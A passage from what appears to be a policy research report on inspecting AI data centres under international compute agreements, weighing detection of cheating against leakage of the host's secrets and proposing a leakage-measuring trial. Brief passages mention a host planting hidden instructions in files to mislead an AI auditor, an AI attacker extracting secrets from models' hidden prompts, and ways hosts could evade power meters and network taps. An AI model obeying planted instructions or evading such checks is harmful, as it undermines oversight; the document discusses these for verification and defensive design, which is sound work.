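Scher and Thiergart also suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the host's code. The inspectors would watch sample jobs run and learn which patterns of power use and network traffic belong to permitted work. They could then monitor the site from outside more accurately. But the visit reveals the code, and someone could use the labelled samples to train a classifier to recognise the host's other jobs.

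A more private option is to make the forbidden activity impractical. Scher and Thiergart would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a model's answers to users but not the large amounts of data that chips exchange during training. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second per chip, one group would take about 62 years to perform $10^{26}$ operations. Inspectors could therefore check the number of chips and the wiring without seeing any code. However, the host couldn't use those chips for permitted large-scale training, and new methods of training over slow connections could make the limit ineffective.

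Baker and colleagues combine inspection methods in six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. The table lists these layers and adds a likely way each could leak sensitive information.

| Layer | Evidence it provides | How secrets could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what the chips did | A flaw in the chip's own protection |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | A tap that stores or sends more than agreed |
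| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar readings | Patterns that identify the type of work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Private reports from staff | Background details in a report |
| Staff interviews | Answers and inconsistencies | Questions that stray beyond the rule |
| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can collect | No agreed limit on collection |

Several layers of inspection make cheating harder because a host has to defeat every layer. They also give the inspector more information to combine. A tap that reveals only traffic volume and an interview that reveals only staff shifts might together show which team uses which servers.

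### The cost of zero-knowledge proofs

With zero-knowledge proofs, the inspector's machines would not have to handle the host's records. Cankaya treats them as a backup plan until they require less computation, and cites two systems that prove a model produced a given output. ZKML took roughly an hour to produce a proof for a model with 81 million weights, using 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory. The more recent zkLLM took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 chip for a language model with 13 billion weights and a text of 2,048 word fragments.

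That is about 0.4 seconds per fragment, far less than the hundreds to thousands of seconds that Rinberg and colleagues reported. The difference may arise because zkLLM's figure is for a single pass over a finished text, while a model generating text makes a new pass for each fragment.

Cankaya calculates what such proofs could achieve for a fleet of 200,000 chips. The last column shows the largest share of records that could still be false, at 95 per cent confidence, after a day in which every proof succeeded.

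| Proofs per day | Chips needed for a 13-billion-weight model | Chips needed for a model 100 times larger | Largest share of false records |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 1 | 10 | 2.7% |
| About 1,100 | 10 | 100 | 0.28% |
| About 11,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.028% |
| About 108,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.0028% |

The figures for the larger model assume that the computation needed for proofs keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in zkLLM's tests on smaller models. Cankaya assumes that the fleet answers 17 billion requests a day with the smaller model, so even 0.028 per cent is nearly 5 million requests a day. The proofs show only that the declared model produced the answers. To show that nobody used the model for a forbidden purpose, the host would also have to prove the result of a screening program.

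Standard systems also reveal the model's architecture, although Cankaya cites a newer method that reveals only the approximate size of image-recognition networks. A proof may also not reproduce the original answer exactly, because the proofs use whole numbers, whereas AI chips round decimals at each step. Imitating that rounding inside a proof is still an open research problem.

Cankaya doesn't estimate how much computation it would take to prove a training run, but the zkLLM result allows a rough estimate. Processing 2,048 fragments with 13 billion weights takes about $5 \times 10^{13}$ operations, so the chip proved around $6.6 \times 10^{10}$ operations a second. If training operations took as long to prove, 10,000 such chips would need about 1,400 years to prove a run of $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. If proofs for a larger model took a tenth as long per operation, the chips would still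 need about 140 years.

The host could prove a sample of the training steps instead of all of them. But each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so the host would have to save and hash the weights at many points during the run. One reader of Cankaya's draft doubts that low-overhead spot checks can work for training at all. Cankaya suggests starting with checks on models in use, and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

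### Pilots of confidential evaluation

Governments and companies have begun to work on confidential tests of AI models, in friendlier conditions than an inspection by a rival state. NIST's *Announcement* describes a research agreement between the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on data its owners can't share. They plan to study how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the test must stay secret. According to *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* (Collins, 2026), they will use OpenMined's PySyft, which lets researchers analyse private data without seeing it or receiving a copy.

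The agreement sets up research but reports no results. Even if PySyft works as intended, researchers still learn something from the answers to their questions. A trial would have to check that nobody copied the data and measure what researchers could infer from those answers.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has also launched a programme to evaluate models on blind data sets. Keeping the data sets blind protects the inspector's secrets but not the host's.

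Cankaya describes *Agentic Witnessing*, a protocol for audits in secure enclaves (also called trusted execution environments). An AI auditor reads private files inside the enclave and answers each question with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer reveals at most 2 bits, so 50 questions could reveal up to 100 bits. This limit is built into the design and doesn't measure what someone learned. The protocol's developers warn that a host could hide instructions in the files to mislead the auditor.

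Hausenloy and Li built an AI inspector that uses power, temperature and other readings to classify whether chips are training a model or running one. It reports a verdict, its confidence and the signals it relied on. Listing the signals makes errors easier to find, but can reveal much more about the host's work than a single answer chosen from four options.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. These evaluators could learn a great deal from meetings and casual conversations, and would have months to connect what they heard. Limiting a device's output cannot prevent this. Their work would resemble a long inspection more closely than a software test does, but the company would have admitted them voluntarily.

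None of these projects appears to have published a measurement of leakage. They try to prevent leakage through restricted access, short answers or confidential computing. Successful pilots could show that these methods are practical, but not how much the evaluators learned.

### How ordinary records can reveal military work

Military work is especially hard to hide because the same chips can be used for civilian and military purposes. A War on the Rocks article cites a comparison by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large data centre is as visible as a silo, but its purpose can be as ambiguous as a fermenter's. An inspector checking the size of a training run might also learn which sites support national security and how quickly a state could redirect its computing in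 a crisis.

Several weak clues can be revealing together. Suppose an inspector initially thinks a hall has a 10 per cent chance of doing military work, then notices four things. The figures below are invented, and the clues are assumed to be independent of each other given the hall's purpose.

| Clue | How much likelier in a military hall | Belief from this clue alone | Belief after combining clues so far |
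|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs grow larger during a foreign crisis | 3 times | 25% | 25% |
| Work follows a different schedule from other halls | 2 times | 18% | 40% |
| The hall has its own separate staff | 3 times | 25% | 67% |
| The host refuses entry | 4 times | 31% | 89% |

A host that assessed each item separately might release the job sizes, schedules and staff lists, because none of them alone raises the inspector's estimated probability of military work above 25 per cent. Together they raise it to 67 per cent, and the refusal then makes military work very likely. The clues would be weaker evidence if they had a common innocent cause, such as a government weather service that needed extra computing during the crisis.

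### Better analysis and fixed reports

A War on the Rocks article argues that better analysis makes inspections both more effective and more intrusive. Software that detects a forbidden training run can also infer a laboratory's schedule from a series of compliance reports. Even a narrow report, combined with satellite images and hiring and supply records, may help show how ready a state is to mobilise its computing. The host also has to worry about what future software will find in data the inspector stores today.

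Suppose better software made the earlier power meter right 95 per cent of the time instead of 80, using the same data. A reading that points to military work would then raise the inspector's estimate of the probability of such work from 10 per cent to 68 per cent, instead of to 31 per cent.

This argument is strongest when the inspector keeps the raw readings. If the records stay with the host and only a verdict leaves, better software inside the sealed system can catch more cheating without increasing the number of possible outputs. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a similar standard, called filterability. It requires that the host be able to check what the inspection collected, kept and disclosed, and that the evidence of compliance be separable from everything else. Whether this could work against a determined state is conjecture, according to the article.

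A fixed reporting format can limit how much a host's reports reveal. The host could send one of two one-word verdicts at noon on the first of each month, whether it had completed one training run or fifty. Twelve such reports convey at most 12 bits a year, and their timing reveals nothing about the host's schedule. But a rival could still compare the reports with power use seen from outside, and a monthly report may arrive too late to warn of a dangerous run. The format also fails if the host adds an explanation whenever something unusual happens, because the presence of an explanation then reveals that something unusual happened.

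### Refusals and separate military sites

Refusals are harder to standardise. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Such a rule discourages cheating, but a host with permitted military work to hide must choose between exposing it and looking guilty.

Suppose a site has 100 halls, ten of them military. If the host refuses entry only to those ten, the inspector can identify all of them. A rule that every host must close exactly 20 halls would partly conceal them, since the host could also close ten civilian halls. The inspector's estimate of the chance that any given closed hall is military would still rise from 10 to 50 per cent, and the inspector would know that the 80 open halls are civilian. To reveal nothing through its choices, the host would have to close all 100 halls or choose which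 to close at random, which would probably leave some military halls open. A dishonest host could also hide forbidden work in any closed hall.

States could avoid many of these refusals by keeping military work elsewhere. Harack and colleagues advise them not to put AI facilities near sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware, so that later inspections cause fewer security concerns. This would keep inspectors away from weapons and military staff. It helps less when the armed forces use the same models and chips as civilian customers. Moving military jobs out just before an inspection could also cause a visible drop in activity. And if the agreement exempts the separate sites, they become an obvious place for a forbidden training run.

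For military sites that an agreement does cover, Harack and colleagues suggest putting the computers in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container at a shared facility, and the host could then move it to a secret location. Sensors inside would detect tampering with the hardware, and the host would relay their signals through its own network to hide the container's location.

The sensors could still reveal the container's location. An inspector might set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake, note exactly when the container's sensors registered it, and repeat this from other places to calculate where the container was. Shielding, less precise sensors and sealed analysis of the readings would make this harder. Repairs would also be difficult, because a container may have to return to the shared facility each time someone opens it. Harack and colleagues call the idea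 highly speculative. They suggest that states might use the containers only to run models and do all major development at larger sites with known locations. The host could then keep the location of its military computers secret while inspectors focused on the sites that train new models.

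## How one trial could measure leakage at an AI facility

A trial to measure leakage needs invented secrets for inspectors to find, inspectors who record their beliefs before and after the visit, and a comparison group that never goes inside. No organisation appears to have published a standard for such a trial. The protocol below draws on evidence from weapons inspections, measuring devices and AI hardware, and nobody has tried it as a whole. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a framework for AI audits by Brundage and colleagues, whose highest level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. They call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". A first trial could be much more modest, with eight servers and one rule to check.

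Suppose the rule is a scaled-down cap of $10^{21}$ operations on any training run. Eight servers hold 64 chips in total, which would reach the cap in about 11 hours at $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second each. The permitted disclosure is a one-word verdict on whether the host kept to the cap.

### Listing the secrets

The host writes each secret as a question with a fixed list of possible answers, so that people can assign a probability to each answer. It also records why the answer is secret, how much it is worth and for how long. After their 2010 exercise, Norway and the United Kingdom recommended asking why each piece of information is classified, because some classified facts would help the inspection if the host disclosed them. For example, the host can disclose details of a building's security and change the arrangements afterwards. The parties can move such facts to the list of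 permitted disclosures before the trial begins.

The questions also need careful wording. In the same exercise, the hosts described the storage building ambiguously, and the two sides ended up with different ideas of what it was for. An inspector who misreads a question will give probabilities for a different one, so the score won't measure leakage.

The host then seals the weights it assigns to the secrets. As Macdonald and Kemp point out, an owner must use the same weights for every inspection method it compares.

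### Building the facility

Small trials of this kind may soon be practical. Cankaya's blog post *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop of about 40 people, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, on checking compliance with future AI agreements. Participants discussed small demonstrations of network taps and secure clusters, using ordinary commercial parts that could be close to what a treaty would need. But a trial with 64 chips can't reproduce how the signals from thousands of chips combine in a hall's power use, so the trial's organisers would have to test a hall's power meter separately, perhaps with readings from a real hall.

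They plant secrets of all four kinds and draw new ones at random for each run.

| Secret | What the organisers plant | What they score |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Random marker strings at known places in the model files | How many markers anyone recovers |
| Architecture and training methods | One of ten designs, which the chips really run | Probability given to the true design |
| Training data | An invented archive, included or left out by the toss of a coin | Probability given to the truth |
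| Military uses | Jobs for an invented military unit, in half of the runs | Probability given to the truth |

Staff should run the chosen design for several days before anyone visits, and make their own rotas, labels and notes. People doing ordinary work unintentionally leave clues, like the empty containers in Field Test 34, that someone scripting a mock facility would probably not think to include.

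Scher and Thiergart, like Harack and colleagues, recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. The organisers could test this advice by placing the military jobs in the inspected building in some runs and at a separate site in others.

In half of the runs, the host also breaks the rule, and the cheating should exploit the known gaps in each instrument. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers an inspector who reads a trusted power meter while the host controls the workload, number formats, clock speeds and idle states of its machines. The analysis assumes that the declared job ran, because a power meter can't confirm it. In one planted violation, the host would therefore declare a job it never runs and use the chips for forbidden training that draws similar power.

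*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) says that a network tap on a data centre's outside links can help to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving, but doesn't directly prevent the work. Another violation in the trial would therefore be for the host to train a forbidden model and keep it in the building. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a data centre's design for hidden rooms, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the design of nuclear sites. To test this, the organisers could put a few servers in a room missing from the plans.

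### Access levels and inspectors

Each level adds to the one before it. The permitted disclosure stays the same throughout.

| Access level | What the inspectors can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | A verdict from a sealed device |
| 2 | An escorted tour on a set route, with a count of the chips |
| 3 | Job logs and power readings |
| 4 | Building plans, camera footage and entry to any room at short notice |

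Each team works at only one level, so practice at a lower level doesn't affect its results at a higher one. Some extra teams should receive the logs without the tour, or the power readings without the logs. Otherwise the organisers couldn't tell which permission caused a leak.

The trial's organisers also have to decide whom the inspectors represent. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, reports that states inspect each other directly, rather than through an international body, under 95 per cent of bilateral treaties. In a trial for an agreement between the United States and China, the mock inspectors should therefore act for a rival state. Their private instructions would be to complete the check and then learn whatever else they can within the rules. People playing neutral officials would probably try less hard to learn anything beyond what the check requires.

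### The control group

An inspector's beliefs may change for reasons unrelated to the visit, such as reading a job advertisement that mentions a certain kind of chip or thinking harder about the question. To separate these effects from the effect of the visit, the organisers recruit everyone from the same pool and randomly assign each person to the inspection or to a control group that has only open sources.

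An invented facility has no public record, so the organisers have to write one, including a planning application, job advertisements and an electricity contract. Everyone first reads a one-page briefing and states probabilities. Both groups then receive the public record and the same amount of time, but only the inspectors visit the facility. At the end, everyone states probabilities again.

Participants should write their answers alone before talking to teammates, so that one confident person doesn't sway the rest. They also need practice on questions with known answers, because someone who has never had their estimates scored may be 90 per cent sure of things that are true only 70 per cent of the time.

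Inspectors can learn from the questions what to look for. The organisers can reduce this effect by adding questions about plausible secrets that the facility doesn't have. They can measure it by showing some inspectors the questions only after the visit and using the other participants' average as these inspectors' starting point. If these inspectors learn much less than those who saw the questions beforehand, part of the measured leakage came from the questionnaire.

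Field Test 34 included a simpler attempt to separate new evidence from prior knowledge. In its paper exercise, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency asked expert teams to judge each weapon twice, first using only the trial's data and then adding whatever else they knew. Across the four levels of access tested, the teams caught 24 per cent of the fakes from the data alone and 31 per cent when they added their own knowledge. People find it hard to ignore what they already know, so a separate control group gives a more reliable comparison.

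### Logging exposures and attacking the records

During each visit, observers list every planted secret that comes into view, with the time and place. Comparing this list with the inspectors' notes and the probabilities they assigned shows which secrets they saw, which they wrote down and which they understood. Field Test 34 counted only which secrets inspectors saw and which they wrote down.

Chatbot tests are a good model for keeping the log. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) used an AI attacker to try to make language models reveal a "flag", a secret planted in their hidden instructions. Software recorded every message with the time and blanked out the flag in the replies, so the attacker could tell whether it had succeeded but never saw the secret, which might have affected later attempts. A human researcher then read the transcripts to check that the attacker had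 not used forbidden files. The organisers of a facility trial could likewise withhold the true answers until every run is over. They would also have to check that inspectors learned the secrets from the facility rather than from an organiser.

A separate attack team then analyses everything the inspectors took away or recorded, including notes, photographs, sensor readings, used devices and dust from their shoes. The team first states probabilities using only the public file, then revises them after each batch of material, so it acts as its own control. If a photograph and a log reveal the same fact, the leak will be attributed to whichever the team sees first, so the organisers should change the order between runs.

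If the inspection uses network taps, the attack team should receive the stored hashes, their arrival times and the list of hashes the inspectors chose to check. It should also try to hide a transmitter in a tap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* does not attempt to solve the problem of physical monitoring to keep out secret communication devices.

Inspection equipment can also expose the host's secrets to people outside the agreement. Cankaya reports that participants at the workshop stressed that it is easy to underestimate great powers' ability to break into computers, and that equipment for checking a treaty must not give attackers new ways in. Part of the attack team should therefore play outsiders who try to reach the host's secrets through the inspectors' sensors.

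### Scoring the probabilities

The **logarithmic rule** scores each answer by the probability it gave to the truth:

$$S = \log_2 p(\text{truth})$$

An answer that gives the truth 100 per cent scores 0, one that gives it 50 per cent scores −1, and one that gives it 10 per cent scores about −3.3. People do best under this rule by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of military work, and says so, can expect a score of −0.97. If they say 60 per cent instead, they can expect −1.09.

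The change in a person's score is the number of bits they have learned, by Macdonald and Kemp's measure. Suppose an inspector's probability for the true architecture rises from 10 to 40 per cent, a gain of 2 bits. Over the same period, the control group's probability rises from 10 to 20 per cent, a gain of 1 bit. The difference is due to the inspection:

$$\log_2\frac{0.40}{0.10} - \log_2\frac{0.20}{0.10} = 2 - 1 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

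Some of that bit may come from the verdict, which the agreement allows the inspector to know. To find out how much, the organisers tell the control group the verdict after it has given its final answers, then ask the same questions again. If the probability it gives the correct design rises from 20 to 25 per cent, perhaps because one of the ten designs was very unlikely to have stayed under the cap, the verdict accounts for about 0.3 bits. The remaining 0.7 bits are leakage.

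A participant who assigns zero probability to the true answer scores minus infinity, which would make any average meaningless, so the organisers should set a minimum of, say, 1 per cent for every possible answer. If they pay participants to do well, they should reward the accuracy of each answer rather than the size of the gain. An inspector paid for the gain could increase it by 2 bits by initially giving the true answer 5 per cent instead of an honest 20.

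Tests of AI systems often use a stricter rule. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026), which studies data theft from groups of cooperating AI agents, counts an attack as successful only if the exact data reaches a specified email address. Exact matching suits the marker strings in the weights, but it would record no leak if an inspector's confidence in the correct architecture rose from 10 to 40 per cent.

People's gains will vary, so group size matters. If individual gains typically differ from the average by 1.5 bits, a comparison of 30 inspectors with 30 controls has a margin of error of about 0.8 bits. This is enough to detect a leak of 1 bit, but not one of 0.3. With 200 in each group, the margin falls to 0.3 bits. The calculation assumes that everyone's result is independent. If four inspectors walk past the same whiteboard, their results are likely to be similar, so they add less information than four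 independent results and the true margin of error is larger.

### How many runs a rare leak needs

An average also reveals little about serious leaks that happen only occasionally. Before the trial, the organisers should define such a leak, for example as any run in which the inspectors or the attack team become at least 90 per cent sure of a true answer that the control group can't identify. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no such leak in $n$ independent runs is $(1-r)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

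$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs without a leak | Highest rate still compatible | Chance of seeing at least one leak if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 30 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 3% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |

Thirty clean runs can't rule out a serious leak in one visit out of ten. Even a rate of 1 per cent may be too high for a long agreement, because monthly inspections for ten years would then have a 70 per cent chance of causing at least one serious leak.

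The runs also have to be independent. Inspectors in Field Test 34 judged weapons 720 times, but these judgements were not all independent because there were only 26 inspectors and nine designs of weapon, real and fake. A trial at one building has the same problem. If its escorts are unusually careful, 300 visits will show that secrets rarely leak there, but will reveal much less about other buildings. The organisers can change the secrets, inspectors and staff between runs, but they would need several buildings to test the effect of the site.

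Running 300 visits at each of the four access levels would take too much work to be realistic. If each visit to the mock facility occupied 12 people for three days, 300 visits per level would take almost 200 person-years, while 30 per level would take around 20. Field Test 34 took about 43 person-years. Testing a device repeatedly takes much less work, so the organisers could run a sealed device through 300 automated checks and limit the human visits to 30 per level.

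For human visits, the organisers could study rare mistakes by causing them. Suppose the host's records suggest that staff leave a secret on a screen in one visit out of 100. In the trial, staff do this deliberately in 20 visits, and the inspectors notice it in 12. The estimated rate of leaks by this route is then $0.01 \times 0.6$, or 0.6 per cent of visits. Measuring a rate that low without staging the mistake would take hundreds of visits. This method covers only mistakes that someone has thought of, and its result depends on how honestly the host records its lapses.

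### Reporting leakage beside detection

The results for each access level should show what the inspectors learned and how well they did their job. The figures below are invented and cover 30 runs at each level, 15 with an honest host and 15 with a cheating one.

| Access level | Leakage about architecture (bits) | Leakage about military work (bits) | Violations caught | Honest hosts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
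| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 5 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 13 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

In this example, the tour added at Level 2 reveals a good deal about military work and catches one more cheat, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The records added at Level 3 reveal more about the architecture but double the number of cheats caught. If the extra teams that received the records without a tour did equally well, the parties could drop the tour.

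The organisers should also report the results separately for each kind of cheating. Inspectors who caught 12 of 15 cheats could be good at catching every kind, or they could be missing every case in which the host declared a job but never ran it. When an honest host fails the check, the run should continue through the dispute, and the leakage figures should include that stage.

### Weak inspectors and invented secrets

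Mock inspectors will be less capable than a state's analysts, who have secret intelligence, better equipment and years to work on what they collect. A trial that finds little leakage is therefore limited evidence that a state would learn little, but serious leakage would still reveal a problem. *AI Integrity* (2026), which recommends that the US government organise mock attacks on AI companies, cites a secret 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver. A team from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. Although the team used only publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment, the exercise showed that the defences were inadequate.

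A trial can also estimate how much leakage depends on the teams' skill. The organisers could use students in some teams, data-centre engineers in others and former intelligence officers in the rest. If leakage rises steeply with expertise, the host should expect a state to learn more than any of the teams did. The organisers could also give some teams a file of true facts that a spy might have obtained, such as the floor plan or the names of senior engineers. The number of possible outputs from a sealed device limits what even the most skilled analyst can learn from it, but a tour has no such limit, so the leakage measured there is only a minimum.

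Planted secrets may be easier or harder to discover than real ones. An invented military programme may stand out because it has no history, or leave too few traces because staff haven't spent years talking about it. A host could check for this by adding a few real secrets that no longer matter, such as the design of a retired model. If inspectors discover the real secrets much more often than the planted ones, the trial is underestimating leakage. The host could also show some of its own engineers a mixture of real and invented facts about similar facilities. If the engineers can identify the invented facts, inspectors with the same knowledge probably could too.

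### Better analysis in later years

Data that reveals little today may reveal more to future software. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA warned in December 2026 that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it when they can. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, cover a joint statement by three US government bodies that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use, but that these discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat". According to CBS News, Anthropic has found a method that quantum computers could use even against encryption designed to resist them, although such threats remain largely hypothetical.

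The trial's organizers should therefore assume that inspectors might eventually read any encrypted records that leave the building. They should also keep a sealed copy of everything the inspectors took away and give it to a new attack team every year. If the first team gained 0.7 bits about the architecture and a team using 2029 software gains 2 bits, the host will have one measurement of how leakage grows. But that measurement would come too late for earlier inspections, and the trend might not hold for later software. Limiting the number of possible outputs protects the host more firmly, because that limit also holds for future software.

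Repeating the analysis works only while the answers remain secret. The organisers could publish the answers for most runs and hold back the rest for later teams.

### Publishing the results

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* comes with its full logs, transcripts and software so that others can check the results. A facility trial can't be as open. Although its secrets are invented, a technique for inferring the mock facility's architecture from its power meter may also work on a real facility. The detection results are sensitive too, because a dishonest host could learn from them which kinds of cheating usually succeed.

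The organisers could publish the protocol, the number of runs, the leakage for each planted secret and the overall detection rates. They would share the attack methods and the results for each kind of cheating privately with hosts and inspectors, with an agreed period to fix the weaknesses before wider release. Some weaknesses, such as leakage through the heat and radio waves that chips give off, may have no quick fix, so their details might have to stay private much longer.

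Secrecy also makes it easier to hide bad results. A host that paid for the trial might publish results only for the access levels that leaked least, or a government that wanted inspections might leave out the runs that went badly. To prevent this, the organisers could give a neutral referee the full plan before the first run and a hash of the complete records after the last. The referee could then confirm that the published figures include every run, without revealing the attack methods.
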